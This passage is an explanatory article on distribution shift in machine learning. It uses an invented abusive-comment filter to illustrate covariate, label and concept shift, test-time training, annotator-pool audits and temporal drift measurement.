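# Distribution shift between annotators, training data and deployment, and test-time training as a remedy

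## How labels, training data and deployment can differ

In supervised machine learning, a model learns from examples that people have labelled and then labels new ones. Developers can reasonably expect its measured accuracy to hold only if the new examples come from the same probability distribution as the old ones. Any departure from that condition is called distribution shift, or dataset shift. It is common because collecting and labelling data takes months or years, and developers often deploy a model somewhere other than where they gathered its data. One proposed remedy is test-time training, in which the deployed model keeps learning from the unlabelled inputs it receives, though whether this helps depends on what has shifted.

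Take a filter for abusive comments. In 2021 a company gathers 10,000 reader comments from news sites in one country. It hires people there to mark each comment as abusive or acceptable, following a page of written instructions, and trains a classifier on the result. The classifier gives every comment a probability of being abusive, and the filter hides the comment if that probability exceeds 50%. In 2026 the company switches the filter on in a second country, where people speak the same language. (The filter is an invented example, and so are all its numbers.)

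If the filter now performs badly, saying that its data are out of date could refer to at least four things. The first is the *annotator pool*, meaning the people who labelled the data, with their place, period, background and instructions. The second is the *source*, the distribution of the training data, which the labelled comments came from. The third is the *target*, the distribution of the data in deployment, which here consists of comments from the second country in 2026. The fourth is whose judgement counts in the target, presumably that of the readers and moderators there, whose idea of abuse decides whether the filter was right to hide a comment.

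Labels, training data and deployment can differ in any combination. Suppose the company had sent its 2021 comments to annotators in a third country, who labelled them by that country's idea of abuse. The filter would then have disagreed with its users from the first day, even though its training comments came from the same place as those users. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes the same situation in medicine. When radiologists outline a brain tumour on a scan by hand, a model trained on their outlines learns to replicate their manual process rather than the underlying anatomy.

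### Two ways to split one distribution

Write X for a comment and Y for its label. The joint distribution P(X, Y) says how often each pairing of comment and label occurs, and probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In the first split, P(X) is how often each comment appears, and P(Y|X) is the *labelling rule*, the probability that a given population at a given time assigns a particular label to a comment. If six annotators in ten call a comment abusive, the probability of that label is 0.6, so the rule includes disagreement between annotators. In the second split, P(Y) is the share of comments that are abusive, and P(X|Y) describes what abusive and acceptable comments each look like.

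*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any difference between the joint distributions in training and in use. The named types of shift differ in which factor of the joint distribution changes and which stays the same.

In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same ("covariate" means an input variable in statistics). In *label shift*, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. In *concept shift*, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input should now get a different label.

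A small calculation shows the differences. Suppose the filter looks only at whether a comment contains an old insult, a newer slang term for the same insult, or neither. For each type of comment, the table gives the number per 10,000 comments and the share that the relevant population would call abusive.

| Situation | Old insult | New slang | Neither | Abusive overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, 2021 | 1,900 (60% abusive) | 100 (60%) | 8,000 (10%) | 20% |
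| Covariate shift | 400 (60%) | 1,600 (60%) | 8,000 (10%) | 20% |
| Label shift | 1,425 (40%) | 75 (40%) | 8,500 (4.7%) | 10% |
| Concept shift | 1,900 (10%) | 100 (60%) | 8,000 (10%) | 10.5% |

In the covariate-shift row, commenters have replaced the old insult with the new slang. They insult each other as often as before, and an annotator of 2021 who knew the slang would have marked the same comments as abusive. The rule the model learned still holds, but the model does worse because it had only 100 comments from which to learn the rule for the new term, which now appears 1,600 times in 10,000. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) describes the general mechanism, in which training covers some region of the inputs too thinly for the model to find good parameters there, and that region later becomes common.

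In the label-shift row, abusive comments have become rarer, perhaps because the sites now ask for verified accounts. The wording of abusive and acceptable comments has not changed, but the share of old-insult comments that are abusive has fallen from 60% to 40%. The old insult occurs in 57% of abusive comments and 9.5% of acceptable ones, so by Bayes' rule its presence multiplies the odds of abuse by six. In 2021 the odds that a comment was abusive were 1 to 4 overall and 3 to 2 if it contained the old insult. Now that abuse is half as common, those odds are 1 to 9 and 2 to 3. A filter that still assigns old-insult comments a 60% probability of abuse will keep hiding some that it should now let through. For this reason, as González and colleagues explain, a classifier's probabilities need recalibrating when the class proportions change.

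The comments in the concept-shift row are exactly the same as in 2021, but people in the second country use the old insult as a friendly form of address and take offence at it only one time in ten. The overall share of abuse is 10.5%, almost the same as under label shift, so a moderator who knew only that abuse had halved could not tell which shift had happened. The moderator would need to know which one it was to repair the filter, because label shift requires correcting its estimate of how common abuse is, while concept shift requires correcting what it counts as abuse.

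### Where the definitions blur

P(Y|X) also changed in the label-shift row because the filter receives only one word of each comment. One word doesn't settle the label, so the probability that a comment is abusive given that word also depends on the background rate of abuse. If the filter received enough of each comment to determine its label with certainty, a fall in abuse would change P(X) but not P(Y|X), and would meet the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, notes this overlap for labels that follow with certainty from the input. González and colleagues remove it by requiring that P(X|Y) also change in covariate shift. The type of a shift therefore depends on both events in the world and the features the model receives.

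Whether a change is covariate shift or concept shift also depends on the choice of X and Y. American names for soft drinks vary by region. The textbook chapter calls this concept shift, while the lecture notes *Distribution shift* (Wong, 2022) give "soda" and "pop" as an example of covariate shift. Both can be right. If the task is to predict what locals call a drink, the name is the label, and moving to another region changes the labelling rule. If the name is just a word in a text being classified for another purpose, the move changes the inputs. For the comment filter, words are always inputs. New slang for an old insult is then covariate shift, while a familiar word with a new meaning is concept shift.

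Some researchers define the types more strictly, by cause and effect. Moreno-Torres and colleagues allow covariate shift only where the input causes the label, and label shift only where the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the annotation. If so, the image causes the annotation. By that test, the text causes the filter's labels, since changing a word may change the annotator's verdict. But Y could also be the writer's hostility, which existed before the comment and shaped it. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) defines the types by the factors alone, which suits the filter better because both causal accounts are partly true of it.

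Names for these shifts vary, so the formula identifies the type of shift more reliably than the name does. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift", "target shift", "prior shift" and "prevalence shift", and some authors use "concept drift" for any kind of dataset shift.

### What each type asks of a repair

The split has a practical use, which Kouw and Loog set out in a short derivation. A developer wants a model with a low expected error on the target, but has labelled examples only from the source. The two are connected by a weight. If each source example counts in proportion to

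P_target(X, Y) / P_source(X, Y)

then the average error over the source examples estimates the error on the target. The full ratio requires labelled data from both sides, which is just what the developer lacks. When one factor is the same on both sides, however, it cancels.

Under covariate shift, the labelling rule cancels out of the weight, leaving P_target(X) / P_source(X), which can be estimated from unlabelled comments. In the table, each training comment with the new slang would count 16 times (1,600 over 100), each comment with the old insult about 0.2 times, and the rest once. If the slang had not existed in 2021, the denominator would be zero, and weighting could not help because there would be no training examples of the slang to weight.

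Under label shift, P(X|Y) is the same in the training and target data, so it cancels out of the importance weight and leaves a ratio of class proportions. If abusive comments made up 20% of the training data but 10% of the target data, each abusive training comment would count half as much, and each acceptable one 1.125 times as much. The developer has to know or estimate how common abuse is in the target data, but doesn't have to relearn what it looks like.

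Under concept shift, P(X) cancels, leaving the ratio of the two labelling rules. Estimating this ratio requires labelled comments from the target, so Kouw and Loog conclude that adaptation is impossible without labelled target data.

### Time, place and culture as causes

Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat changes of time and place as possible causes of these shifts rather than as separate types, and they put biased selection of training examples in the same category. Wong calls changes over time, environment or group orthogonal to the three types, meaning that any of them can accompany any type. We therefore can't tell which factor has changed just from knowing that the filter is five years old and is now used in another country.

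Each of these causes could produce all three kinds of shift. If the filter had stayed in its first country, between 2021 and 2026 new slang could have replaced old (covariate shift), a crackdown on repeat offenders could have reduced the share of abuse (label shift), and a group could have reclaimed a slur as a term of pride (concept shift). If the company had instead moved the filter abroad within a month, the topics and phrases, the amount of abuse, and the friendly uses of rude words would all have been different. Cultural differences could have the same effects without a change of place or time. Two forums in the same city in the same week, one for teenagers who play video games and one for retired teachers, could differ in vocabulary, in how often people are abusive, and in what they count as abuse.

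Medical imaging shows the same pattern. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) attributes label shift to changes in how common a disease is, over time or between regions, and covariate shift to new scanners or a different mix of patients. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) attributes concept shift to revised diagnostic criteria, clinical guidelines or outcome definitions. A hospital that buys a new scanner in the same year that a guideline changes therefore faces both covariate shift and concept shift. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) lists different annotation methods among the sources of concept shift, so the people who label the data can cause it too.

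González and colleagues give an example closer to the filter. A system tracks the share of favourable tweets about a politician through a change in tweet length, like Twitter's 2017 increase in the limit from 140 to 280 characters. The longer tweets change the inputs without making any given opinion more or less favourable. Meanwhile, the politician's popularity rises or falls for unrelated reasons, which changes the class proportions.

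Many corrections assume a single type of shift, so it matters how common such mixtures are. *Automatic dataset shift identification* notes that recalibrating a model for a new rate of disease works only if nothing else has changed. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that simultaneous changes in P(X) and P(Y|X) were rarer than the pure types, and so hard that they considered them impossible to solve. Later work supports their view of the difficulty more than their view of the frequency. Kouw and Loog expect one or more of the shifts in the general case, and warn that learning will then often be impossible unless source and target are related in a way that a method can exploit. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, analyses a type of shift that arises when label shift follows covariate shift or the reverse, and reports criticism that neither assumption alone is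 sufficient for common tasks. A five-year-old filter used in a new country would probably face a mixture of shifts.

### Learning from inputs without labels

After deployment, the company has plenty of new comments but no labels for them. It can still train on them with a *self-supervised task*, which is a training task whose answers come from the input itself. In the standard example, a program rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the model predicts the angle. No annotator is needed because the program sets the angle, but the model has to learn something about the contents of the image to do well. With text, the program can hide a word and have the model fill it in.

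*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that an unlabelled test input "gives us a hint about the distribution from which it was drawn". A blurred photograph, for instance, is evidence that the camera now produces blurred photographs. In *test-time training*, developers train the model on a self-supervised task alongside its main one. In deployment, the model trains further on the self-supervised task with each input before it gives its answer. This is meant to let the model adjust to a shift that its developers did not foresee, without new labels or target data collected in advance.

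For the comment filter, filling in hidden words could reveal that the new slang appears in the same sentences where the old insult used to, which is useful if the labelling rule hasn't changed. According to Xiao and Snoek, the large majority of methods that adapt a model at test time address covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the labelling rule stays the same. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) justifies using unlabelled target data with the intuition that most of a distribution shift is in the inputs and not the labels. This is easy to accept for photographs of objects, since a cat in fog is still a cat, but much less obvious for abuse. When people start using an old insult in a friendly way, the correct label changes, yet the comments can look just as they did in 2021.

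## Checking who labelled the data and whose judgement it records

A filter that receives comments without labels cannot detect that an old insult has become friendly, or that its training labels never matched the judgement of the people it serves. That mismatch amounts to a concept shift on the first day of use, and the evidence for it is in the labelling records. An audit of those records traces the labels from the people who gave them to the people affected by the filter's decisions.

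### What the records should show

The audit first establishes how many annotators there were, how the company recruited them, and which languages and dialects they knew. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) collects earlier findings on how labels vary with the annotator's background. Women were more likely than men to mark a post about gender as sexist. Annotators who didn't know African American English were more likely to mark text in that dialect as racist, even where its speakers might find nothing racist in it. Such annotators are overrepresented on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

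Annotators' attitudes matter as well as their backgrounds. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) cites a finding that people with stronger anti-Black prejudice were less inclined to see hate speech against Black people as a hate crime. A form that records only annotators' age, sex and nationality would not capture such prejudice.

The number of annotators can also mislead. Anthropic's early dataset of helpful and harmless chatbot answers had 115 annotators, but 28 of them made most of the judgements (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). The auditor should therefore count how many labels each person gave.

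The next things to check are where and when the annotators worked. Dates matter even within one project because annotators change with practice. The annotators for *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018) needed less and less surrounding context to label a post as they went on.

The instructions determine what kind of judgement a label records. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) applies Röttger and colleagues' earlier distinction between *prescriptive* and *descriptive* instructions. Under prescriptive instructions, annotators apply a detailed definition of the category, so disagreement counts as error. Under descriptive instructions, the category is left open and annotators give their own view, so disagreement is part of what the researchers want to learn. If the filter's page of instructions was prescriptive, its labels record the judgement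 of whoever wrote the page, as far as the annotators managed to follow it. If it was descriptive, they record the annotators' own judgement.

The auditor also needs to know what the annotators saw while labelling. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes a move from people labelling data themselves to people checking labels suggested by a model. These checkers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree, so some of the judgement recorded in such a dataset is the model's.

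The next thing to check is how the company merged several answers into one label. Majority vote is common, but for *It's Not Just Hate* (2022), annotators met under expert supervision to discuss every disagreement, and sometimes settled on a label that none of them had given alone.

Finally, the auditor compares the annotators with the people the filter will affect. These include readers who see the abuse it misses and writers whose comments it hides, and these groups may differ. If many writers in the second country use a dialect that no annotator spoke, the finding on African American English suggests that the filter will hide too many of their comments.

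### How recruitment sets the label

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70% of people in group A would call a certain comment abusive, but only 30% of people in group B would. The company shows the comment to three annotators and keeps the majority's answer. If all three come from group A, the probability that all of them call it abusive is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the probability that exactly two do is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority therefore labels the comment abusive 78% of the time. If all three come from group B, the same calculation gives 22%.

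| Annotators | Chance that the vote marks the comment as abusive |
|---|---|
| Three from A | 78% |
| Two from A, one from B | 62% |
| One from A, two from B | 38% |
| Three from B | 22% |

Hiring more annotators doesn't help if they all come from the same group. The vote marks the comment as abusive 92% of the time with eleven annotators from group A, but only 8% of the time with eleven from group B. The extra votes reduce the effect of chance, so the label more reliably reflects the majority view of whichever group the company hired. The vote also reduces the annotators' answers to the single label "abusive", so the filter trains with no record that three in ten members of group A disagreed.

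Even with a gap this wide, most of the variation in answers is within the groups. Two annotators from the same group give different answers 42% of the time, compared with 58% for two from different groups. In a pool with equal numbers from A and B, group membership explains only 16% of the variance in answers. (Each group's average lies 0.2 from the overall average of 0.5, which gives a variance between groups of 0.04, out of a total of 0.25.) A study could therefore correctly find that group explains little of the variation between individuals, yet the choice of which group to recruit from could still decide the label, because a majority vote amplifies a group's lean.

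### How far judgements differ between countries

The most direct test gives the same items to people from different countries. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had five American and five mainland Chinese annotators answer evaluative questions about 626 generated images on a five-point scale. Half the images showed American food, clothing and buildings, and half showed Chinese counterparts. Many Americans, for example, associate convenience-store food with low quality, while many people in China see it as a fresh and reliable meal. The two groups' ratings had a correlation of −0.12, so the American ratings were almost no help in predicting the Chinese ones. The average gap between them was 1.77 points, and it reached 2.89 for Chinese food.

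An ordinary dataset would probably show a smaller gap, because the researchers chose many of these images to divide the pools. Even so, both pools rated 227 images high and another 39 low. Ten annotators can't represent two countries, and these ten were all fluent in both cultures, which probably narrowed the differences.

In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) worked with material closer to the filter's, collecting 9,600 YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria. Three annotators in each country decided whether each comment referred to gender and, if so, whether negatively, positively or neutrally. Each panel labelled only its own country's comments, so we can't tell whether Kenyans would have judged the Nigerian comments differently.

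The study does show that the same instructions and voting rule can work better in some countries than in others. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the combined label, it was 0.77 in India, 0.72 in Kenya and 0.47 in Nigeria. Even when a majority of the panel considered a comment to be about gender, there was sometimes no majority on the attitude it expressed. This happened with 1.0% of such comments in India, 3.1% in Kenya and 18.9% in Nigeria. A company that dropped the comments without a majority would lose a much larger share of the Nigerian data than of the Indian data.

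Small panels of annotators hide much of the disagreement. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four datasets for content moderation, including one that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues published in 2024. In that dataset, about 32 people rated each of 4,554 messages for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Raters were unanimous on only 0.5% of the messages, and on 60% no rating received more than half the votes. Three annotators per message would have given little idea of how widely opinions varied, although unanimity is hard to reach among 32 people and neighbouring points on the scale may mean nearly the same thing.

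### Telling a difference of judgement from a mistake

Annotators may also disagree because some are careless or because they understand the instructions differently. To check for carelessness, an auditor can compare agreement within each pool with agreement between pools, since random mistakes lower both. In the image study, alpha was 0.86 among the Americans and 0.74 among the Chinese annotators, so each pool was fairly consistent even though the two disagreed. Lee and colleagues also asked everyone how American or Chinese each image was. Both pools gave almost the same answers, so the gap can't be explained by one pool failing to recognise the content.

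High agreement within a pool of annotators doesn't prove that they share a judgement. Munir and colleagues describe annotators in insecure jobs who give the answers they think the client wants, because an honest but unusual answer could cost them money.

Unclear instructions are harder to detect, because the same wording may confuse a whole pool of annotators. *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* developed its guidelines in several steps. Its first criterion, that hate speech is a deliberate attack, proved open to different interpretations. Its annotators also argued over the second, that the attack must be directed at a specific group. If a clearer definition resolves a disagreement, the wording probably caused it.

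Some of the Nigerian comments may combine both problems. Annotators agreed that a phrase like "man must hustle" referred to gender, but disagreed on whether it was a description, a compliment or a stereotype. They had only the text of the comment, without the video or the surrounding discussion. More context would probably have settled some of these cases, while others might have remained open because people hear the phrase differently. Showing annotators a few dozen such comments in full context could give a rough idea of how many cases fall into each group.

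### Preference data for language models

Chatbot developers collect a different kind of judgement, in which annotators read several answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the chosen ones. Auditors can ask the same questions about this preference data, starting with who chose. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 40% of the participants in PRISM, a preference dataset with participants in 75 countries, were recruited in the United States and Britain. For UltraFeedback, another widely used dataset, AI systems provided the feedback. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) found cultural content in 18% of UltraFeedback's prompts, compared with 65% of the documents in a large collection of web text used for initial training.

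Instructions to annotators vary just as much. Kirk and colleagues report in their survey that Google gave annotators for its LaMDA model a detailed definition of safety based on its own AI principles, while Anthropic mostly let its annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset has unusually full records. In two rounds in 2025, 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons, with instructions to rely solely on their own opinions. The researchers tried to match the population of AI users in each country, and they report where they failed. In India, 69% of the annotators were men and 74% were under 35. Annotators over 55 had trouble with the software. All annotators needed some English, which may have kept out less educated people in the non-English-speaking countries.

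To compare countries, the researchers used the polling firm YouGov to run a separate survey of 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the five countries. Each participant chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. Three of the answers expressed different values, ranging for example from traditional to secular, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer. Preferences for these values varied widely within every country, but their overall distribution was similar in all five. This is good evidence that nationality explains only part of the disagreement between people.

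However, the main analysis left out every case in which a participant chose the default answer, and countries differed widely in how often that happened. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The default answers mostly expressed secular values or an emphasis on individual freedom, but participants may have liked or disliked them for other reasons, such as their style.

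The size of the difference between countries also depends on the subject. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the answers that 500 people in five countries gave to an international survey of values. It guessed each person's country correctly 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Such surveys ask about matters like religion and family. Zhang and colleagues used everyday prompts, and they suspect this is why they found so little difference between countries.

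The classifier also used many answers from each person. Suppose that 60% of people in one country and 40% in another agree with each of 41 unrelated statements. Counting how many statements a person agrees with would identify their country about 90% of the time, although a single answer would identify it only 60% of the time. High accuracy on whole questionnaires is therefore compatible with modest gaps on each question. When annotators label a single comment, the relevant gap is the one on a single item.

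Even a perfectly representative pool of annotators can choose only from the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues sampled answers from 21 language models and found that a set of four answers from the same model included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. When they asked models to write four answers with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Without that instruction, annotators who wanted a traditional answer would usually have had no way to record that preference.

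### Whether model judges reproduce the gap

Developers now often replace human annotators with a language model "judge" that rates or compares answers. Lee and colleagues tested six such judges, three from American developers and three from Chinese developers, on their 626 images. On average, the judges' ratings differed from the American pool's by 1.37 points and from the Chinese pool's by 1.03.

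The judges were closer to the Chinese pool largely because they were lenient. They rarely gave either of the two lowest ratings, even to images that the Americans had rated that low, and the Chinese pool was more lenient on most of the disputed images. The result could have been reversed with a set of images that the Americans rated more leniently. The judge's country of origin made a difference of only about 0.1 points. Telling a judge to answer as an American or a Chinese person moved its ratings in the expected direction, but not far enough. Showing it five sample ratings from one of the pools strengthened the shift.

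These judges therefore replaced the disagreement between the two pools with a generous scale of their own. Lai and colleagues found a related problem in text moderation. The larger models in their study were more confident than the smaller ones in exactly the cases where a model gave a message a rating that none of its human annotators had given. All four models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the pattern may not hold for the largest models.

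If the company wants a language model to label comments from the second country, it should first compare the model's labels with those of each relevant group there. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting these comparisons separately, because an average can hide that a model matches one group's labels but not another's.

### When the records are missing

The company may have bought its labels from a vendor that kept few records. Individual votes are the most valuable records to look for, even if they identify each annotator only by an anonymous number. If the same annotators repeatedly side with one another, the pool probably contained groups with different standards, because random mistakes wouldn't produce that pattern. If only the merged labels survive, nobody can tell a unanimous decision from a two-to-one vote.

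In that case, the company can treat the annotator pool as unknown and ask people in the second country to relabel a few hundred of the 2021 comments. Some labels will change by chance. For the comment that 70% of group A would call abusive, two separate panels of three from group A give different labels 34% of the time. The company therefore needs two new panels, so it can compare them with each other as well as with the old labels. Suppose the new panels disagree with each other on 10% of comments, but each disagrees with the old labels on 22%. Chance alone wouldn't explain the 22%, so the company would have reason to think the old labels record a different judgement. It still wouldn't know whether the difference came from the country, the year or the instructions.

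### Labels that age

Labels can go out of date even within one country, because people's norms change or the company rewrites its guidelines. Relabelling the same comments can separate these causes. Suppose annotators in 2021 marked 20% of a sample as abusive. In 2026, the company recruits two similar panels in the same country to relabel it. The panel with the 2021 instructions marks 16% as abusive, and the panel with the current instructions marks 23%. The fall from 20% to 16% suggests norms have relaxed, and the rise from 16% to 23% suggests the new guidelines are stricter. If the company used only the current instructions, it would find a net rise of three points and couldn't separate the two effects.

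Studies with this design are hard to find. *Digital Guardians* (2025) describes relabelling German newspaper comments, but to correct errors. GPT-4o classified nearly 1,600 test comments, and its labels differed from the existing ones in 314 cases. Three people then relabelled those 314 comments without knowing the earlier labels, and they agreed with GPT-4o in about 64% of cases. The share of hate speech in the test set rose from 20.7% to 25.2%.

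About one label in eight changed, which is a lot for a dataset used to evaluate other models. It's less clear why they changed. The original annotators may have made mistakes, or the new ones may have had different standards, and a second vote on a borderline comment often differs from the first. The choice of comments to relabel also depended on GPT-4o, so any mistake it shared with the original annotators stayed in the data.

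A change of guidelines is easier to study because researchers can apply the old and new definitions to the same posts. For *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023), ten law students labelled posts according to legal definitions of hate speech, including provisions of Canada's Criminal Code. The researchers then compared how many posts counted as hate speech under these definitions and under earlier ones. Such a comparison isolates the effect of the definition only if similar people apply both, because law students in their twenties may judge a post differently from other annotators who follow the same guidelines.

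Old material also disappears. In 2022, *It's Not Just Hate* estimated that about 25% of the tweets in its dataset were no longer accessible, because users had deleted them or the accounts were suspended, deleted or private. Suspended accounts probably wrote more than their share of the abuse, so the surviving tweets may be milder than the original set. To check its labels for ageing, the company needs to keep the text of its 2021 comments, each annotator's vote and the dated instructions.

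## Measuring the loss across years and places

Once the company has dated comments and labels it trusts, it can estimate, before switching the filter on, how much accuracy the filter will lose. Developers commonly set aside a random tenth of their labelled data, train on the rest and report accuracy on that tenth. This doesn't measure the loss, because both parts come from the same months, sites and annotators. A good score shows only that the filter can handle other comments from 2021.

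Collecting several years of data doesn't help if the company still splits it randomly into training and test sets, because both sets will contain comments from every year. The filter can learn 2024 slang from some of that year's comments before the company tests it on the others. In deployment, it will encounter slang that appeared after its training ended.

### Splitting by date

A more realistic test is to train the filter on comments written up to a certain date and test it on later ones. Suppose the company had kept labelling 10,000 comments a year in its first country until 2024, setting aside 1,000 from each year for testing. It could then train one filter on the comments from 2021, another on those from 2021 and 2022, and so on.

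Since 20% of comments are abusive, a filter that let everything through would be 80% accurate. The company therefore uses *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of abusive comments the filter hides and the share of acceptable comments it lets through. A filter that let everything through would score 50%. The table gives invented scores for the four filters, in per cent.

| Filter trained up to | Tested on 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
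|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 88 | 85 | 79 | 76 |
| 2022 | 88 | 87 | 81 | 78 |
| 2023 | 88 | 87 | 84 | 80 |
| 2024 | 88 | 87 | 84 | 83 |

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) calls such a table a *temporal drift matrix*. The diagonal, which runs from 88 down to 83, gives each filter's score on the last year of its training data. The cells to the right of the diagonal give its scores on later years. A random split across all four years would give a score of about 86%, roughly the average of the bottom row, but a company that deployed the 2023 filter in 2024 would have got 80%.

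With 1,000 test comments per year, 200 of them abusive, chance alone can move a score in the table by about three points in either direction. The fall from 88 to 76 is far too large to be chance, but a two-point difference between one year and the next could be noise.

The matrix includes changes in what people consider abusive only if annotators labelled each year's comments that year. If the 2021 annotators labelled all four years, it measures only how well the filter classifies new comments under the 2021 labelling rule.

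Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, assembled five datasets for such tests: American high-school yearbook portraits, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and the titles of scientific preprints. The main test compared performance on held-out examples from before a cut-off date with performance on later examples. Each dataset had one cut-off, such as 1970 for the portraits and 2015 for the headlines. A second test evaluated models at each point in time on the next few periods and recorded their average and worst-period performance. In both tests, performance fell by 20% on average.

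Yao and colleagues accepted only datasets with a substantial drop, so their results show that large losses occur in quite different fields, not how much a typical model loses. They also cite a model that estimated the incidence of flu from internet searches. It performed remarkably well in 2008 but predicted twice the actual incidence in 2013.

### Aged models and harder data

In the invented matrix, the filter trained on 2021 loses 12 points by 2024. Even the filter trained up to 2024 scores only 83% on that year, five points less than the first filter scored on 2021. The comments of 2024 may be harder to classify, perhaps because writers use more irony, or the annotators may have disagreed more often. Roughly five of the 12 points may therefore come from harder data and seven from the first filter's age. A row of the matrix mixes these two effects, so age is better measured down a column,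 where different filters are tested on the same comments.

Some of the seven points may also come from the amount of training data, since the 2024 filter was trained on four times as many comments as the 2021 filter. The company could check this by training both filters on the same number of comments.

Records of emergency calls contain an example of a change in difficulty. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) used 2.6 million incidents from the Valencian region of Spain, from 2014 to 2025, to train and test classifiers that predict from dispatchers' notes whether a patient's life is in immediate danger. The tests used past records rather than a live system, but they show both effects clearly. Models trained only on 2014 did worst across the other years, because the service changed its protocols and its data storage system at the end of that year.

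Every model scored unusually high on cases from 2020, whichever years it had trained on. Fernández-Narro and colleagues attribute this to the COVID-19 lockdown, which reduced the variety of injuries and routine emergencies and so made the remaining cases easier to classify. Someone who compared only 2020 with 2021 could have mistaken the return of ordinary cases for a sudden decline in the model.

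Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, propose a way to separate ageing from difficulty. Write A(t, τ) for the accuracy of a model trained at time t and tested on data from time τ. They divide it by the accuracy of a model trained on data from τ itself:

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

The model in the denominator is a *target oracle*, which shows roughly what accuracy was achievable on that period's data. If later data are harder for both models, both accuracies fall and the ratio stays near 1, but if only the old model does worse, the ratio falls. The ratio is capped at 1 when the old model beats the oracle. For the 2021 filter tested on 2024 data, the ratio is 76/83, or 0.92.

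They derive two measures from this ratio. The *temporal adaptation score* compares a model's average accuracy over the next several periods with the oracles' average over the same periods. The *stability horizon* is how long the ratio stays above a chosen threshold. A third measure, the *drift horizon*, is the time at which the summed differences between a model's initial accuracy and its accuracy in each later period, ignoring small ones, pass a limit.

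In the yearbook task, which is to tell male from female students in portraits, one model's accuracy around 1970 was 99% on portraits from its training period but 77% on later ones. Its temporal adaptation score was still about 90%, so the oracles must have averaged about 86% on those later years. That would mean roughly 13 of the 22 lost points came from harder portraits and 9 from the model's age. Iovine and colleagues suggest that the two classes had become less visually distinct.

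A score of 90% makes the old model look better than it was, because guessing gives 50% accuracy on two equally common classes. The oracles were 36 points better than guessing and the old model was 27 points better, so the old model kept only about three quarters of their advantage. The stability horizon has the same problem. Iovine and colleagues set its threshold at 0.6 for satellite images, which come in dozens of categories. A comment filter that guessed at random in 2024 would still count as stable under that threshold, since 50/83 is slightly more than 0.6. For a two-class task, it would be better to subtract the accuracy of guessing from both accuracies before dividing.

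Scores are also hard to compare between training methods because each method has its own oracle. On the yearbook portraits, a method called CORAL averaged 87.5% on later years, and a model trained further on each new year's data averaged 92.4%. But their temporal adaptation scores were almost identical, at 96.3% and 96.2%, because the oracles trained with CORAL were also less accurate. A company choosing between methods should compare them all with the same strong oracle.

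The drift horizon doesn't use an oracle, so it can't separate ageing from difficulty, and it also counts a rise in accuracy as drift. On the satellite images it averaged around six years for most methods, which Iovine and colleagues interpret as a common limit to adaptation. But they could look only six years ahead, and they recorded a 7 whenever a model didn't reach the drift threshold by then. For the one method whose yearly values they list, eight of the ten values are 7, so the average depends mostly on how far ahead they could look.

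All these measures need labels from the later period, so they describe past losses. The company can use them to see how quickly its earlier filters aged and assume that the next one will age at a similar rate. That assumption would fail after a sudden change like the new dispatch protocols in Valencia.

### Which models age fastest

Holzinger and Colletti used drift matrices to test whether some kinds of neural network lose less performance over time than others. They trained about 20 models on each of three datasets. The first was a larger version of the yearbook collection, with 37,921 portraits from 1905 to 2013. The second was a sample of 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, from which the models predicted the star rating. The third was the titles and abstracts of scientific preprints from 2000 to 2025, which the models sorted into seven subject categories. As in the filter example,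 each model trained on all the data up to a cut-off date.

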